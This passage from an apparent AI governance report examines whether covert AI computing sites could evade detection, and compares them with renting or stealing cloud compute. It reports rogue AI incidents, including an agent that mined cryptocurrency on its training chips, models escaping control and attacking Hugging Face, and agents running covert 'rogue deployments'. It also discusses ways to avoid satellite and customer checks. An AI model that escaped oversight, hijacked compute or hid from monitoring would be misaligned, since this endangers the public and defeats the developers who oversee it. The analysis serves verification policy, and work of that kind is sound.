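Software can often restart an interrupted job on spare machines, so not every interruption requires a repair. If half of the interruptions permanently disabled an eight-chip server, a 10,000-chip site would lose about 19 chips a day, or 10% of its chips in 54 days. An owner with enough spares at the start could perhaps finish a two-month training run without repairing anything, but would have much less hardware left for the next one.

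This calculation is probably too optimistic for a site in a collapsed state, where dust, heat and unstable power would damage equipment faster. It also leaves out the network. Teague and colleagues explain that technicians regularly have to unplug and reconnect network parts or clean dust from optical fibres, and they consider this hands-on work the main obstacle to large training runs underwater. Technicians could enter a building on land, but the owner would have to persuade skilled people to live there.

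Microsoft's underwater test capsule, Project Natick, suggests that simpler equipment can run without maintenance visits. Fewer than 1% of its 864 servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But Natick had no AI chips, and its sealed nitrogen atmosphere protected the servers from corrosion.

Running finished models is much less sensitive to failures than training them. If each copy uses two chips, a faulty chip stops only one copy. A small site that only ran models could work for months with occasional visits from one technician. The need for repairs therefore mainly hinders the large sites that satellites are already most likely to reveal.

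An AI system would have to hire people for all this work, since it can't reconnect a cable or refuel a generator itself. Each person it hired could later inform on it.

### Renting or stealing computing instead

Anyone who wants computing power can rent it from a cloud company, and a criminal or a rogue AI system may be able to steal it. At the prices above, renting 1,000 H100s would cost $60,000 to $96,000 a day and require no generators, guards or smuggled chips. The machines would be in an ordinary data center, where heat and power use are already expected.

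The known incidents all follow this pattern. Researchers at a laboratory linked to the Chinese retail company Alibaba were training an experimental AI agent called ROME when it began using its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, nobody had told it to, and the researchers considered the behaviour a side effect of its training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which monitors network traffic, flagged the activity. A thermal satellite would not have revealed the mining, because the chips were in a data center that was expected to give off heat.

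Neither of two rogue AI incidents reported in 2026 involved building anything. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that looked for poorly protected AI systems online and recruited them for cryptocurrency mining.

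None of these systems is known to have set itself up permanently on computers of its own. According to Sourbut (2026), *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, AI systems have broken into other people's systems and out of test environments, but full escape remains hypothetical. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its tests, even as models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In their own experiment, Air and colleagues used deliberately vulnerable machines and told the models which ones to target. They think finding suitable machines would be the main difficulty in the real world, since few servers on the internet have powerful enough chips.

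An AI system might not need to leave its developer to run covertly. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and summarised the results in *Progress Report March* (2026). It concluded that AI agents there plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Such agents would run on some of the best AI hardware in the world, in buildings listed in public catalogues.

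Finding stolen or misused computing therefore depends on network logs, billing records and checks on customers. Customer checks are still uncommon in proposals for AI agreements. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would make computing providers verify customers' identities, and one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

Rented computing is risky for a rogue user because the provider can switch it off within minutes of noticing, whereas nobody can do that to computers running on a generator in a militia's compound. Covert computing in a collapsed state is still unlikely today because easier options exist. It could become more plausible under a strict agreement that had governments monitor every large data center and every cloud customer, which is also when somebody would be most likely to pay for a search.

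### How much computing would be dangerous?

Some researchers would argue that a hidden site small enough to escape detection is also too small to matter much. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expects loss of control of an AI system to become more likely and more severe as the system is given more computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly focuses on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller ones.

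The difference in scale between a hidden site and the largest known ones supports this position. A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue. Its owner could not train a model that rivals the leading ones, and governments and companies could defend themselves with better models running on far more hardware. To close that gap, the owner would need tens of thousands of chips, as well as a power station, technicians and deliveries, which would make the site conspicuous.

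Others would reply that a dangerous AI system need not be the most powerful one. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated the computing needed for various AI-assisted attack campaigns and found that ten V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, would provide more than the upper estimate for every campaign. At 300 watts each, the chips together draw about 3 kW, less than one mining machine, and they cost thousands of dollars second-hand. The models that Air and colleagues tested need similarly modest hardware. No search for power, heat or light would find equipment this small, in a collapsed state or anywhere else.

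The V100 estimate covers how much computing is needed, not how capable the models are. *Small models, big threats* says that models of that size may not yet be capable enough for every campaign, but predicts that they soon will be. It also considers individual attacks, which are less dangerous than an AI system that nobody can stop. Air and colleagues add that the most capable models may need specialised equipment and much more hardware than the ones they copied.

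The two positions are partly about different dangers. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on unsettled factual questions, several of which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open.

One is how much a small owner can improve a finished model. If further training can make an ordinary model dangerous, the owner doesn't need a large site, because somebody else has already done the training that requires one. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would limit such further training to 10²³ calculations. Under the same assumptions as for the earlier limits, 100 H100-equivalents could reach that in about 15 days, so a 100 kW site would be enough to break the rule. Letting a model compute for longer on each problem may also make it more capable. If the gains are large, the number of chips running the model matters as well as the number that trained it, and larger sites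 regain some importance.

Another is how quickly better methods reduce the computing that a given ability requires, and whether finding those methods takes large experiments. If it does, a small hidden group would have to wait for others to publish their discoveries; otherwise, it could make progress while staying hidden. Spreading training across distant sites could also help a group avoid detection. If this works for models a hundred times larger than those in DeepMind's tests, an owner could divide a 10 MW training run among a hundred sites of 100 kW, and even training would no longer need a lot of power in one place.
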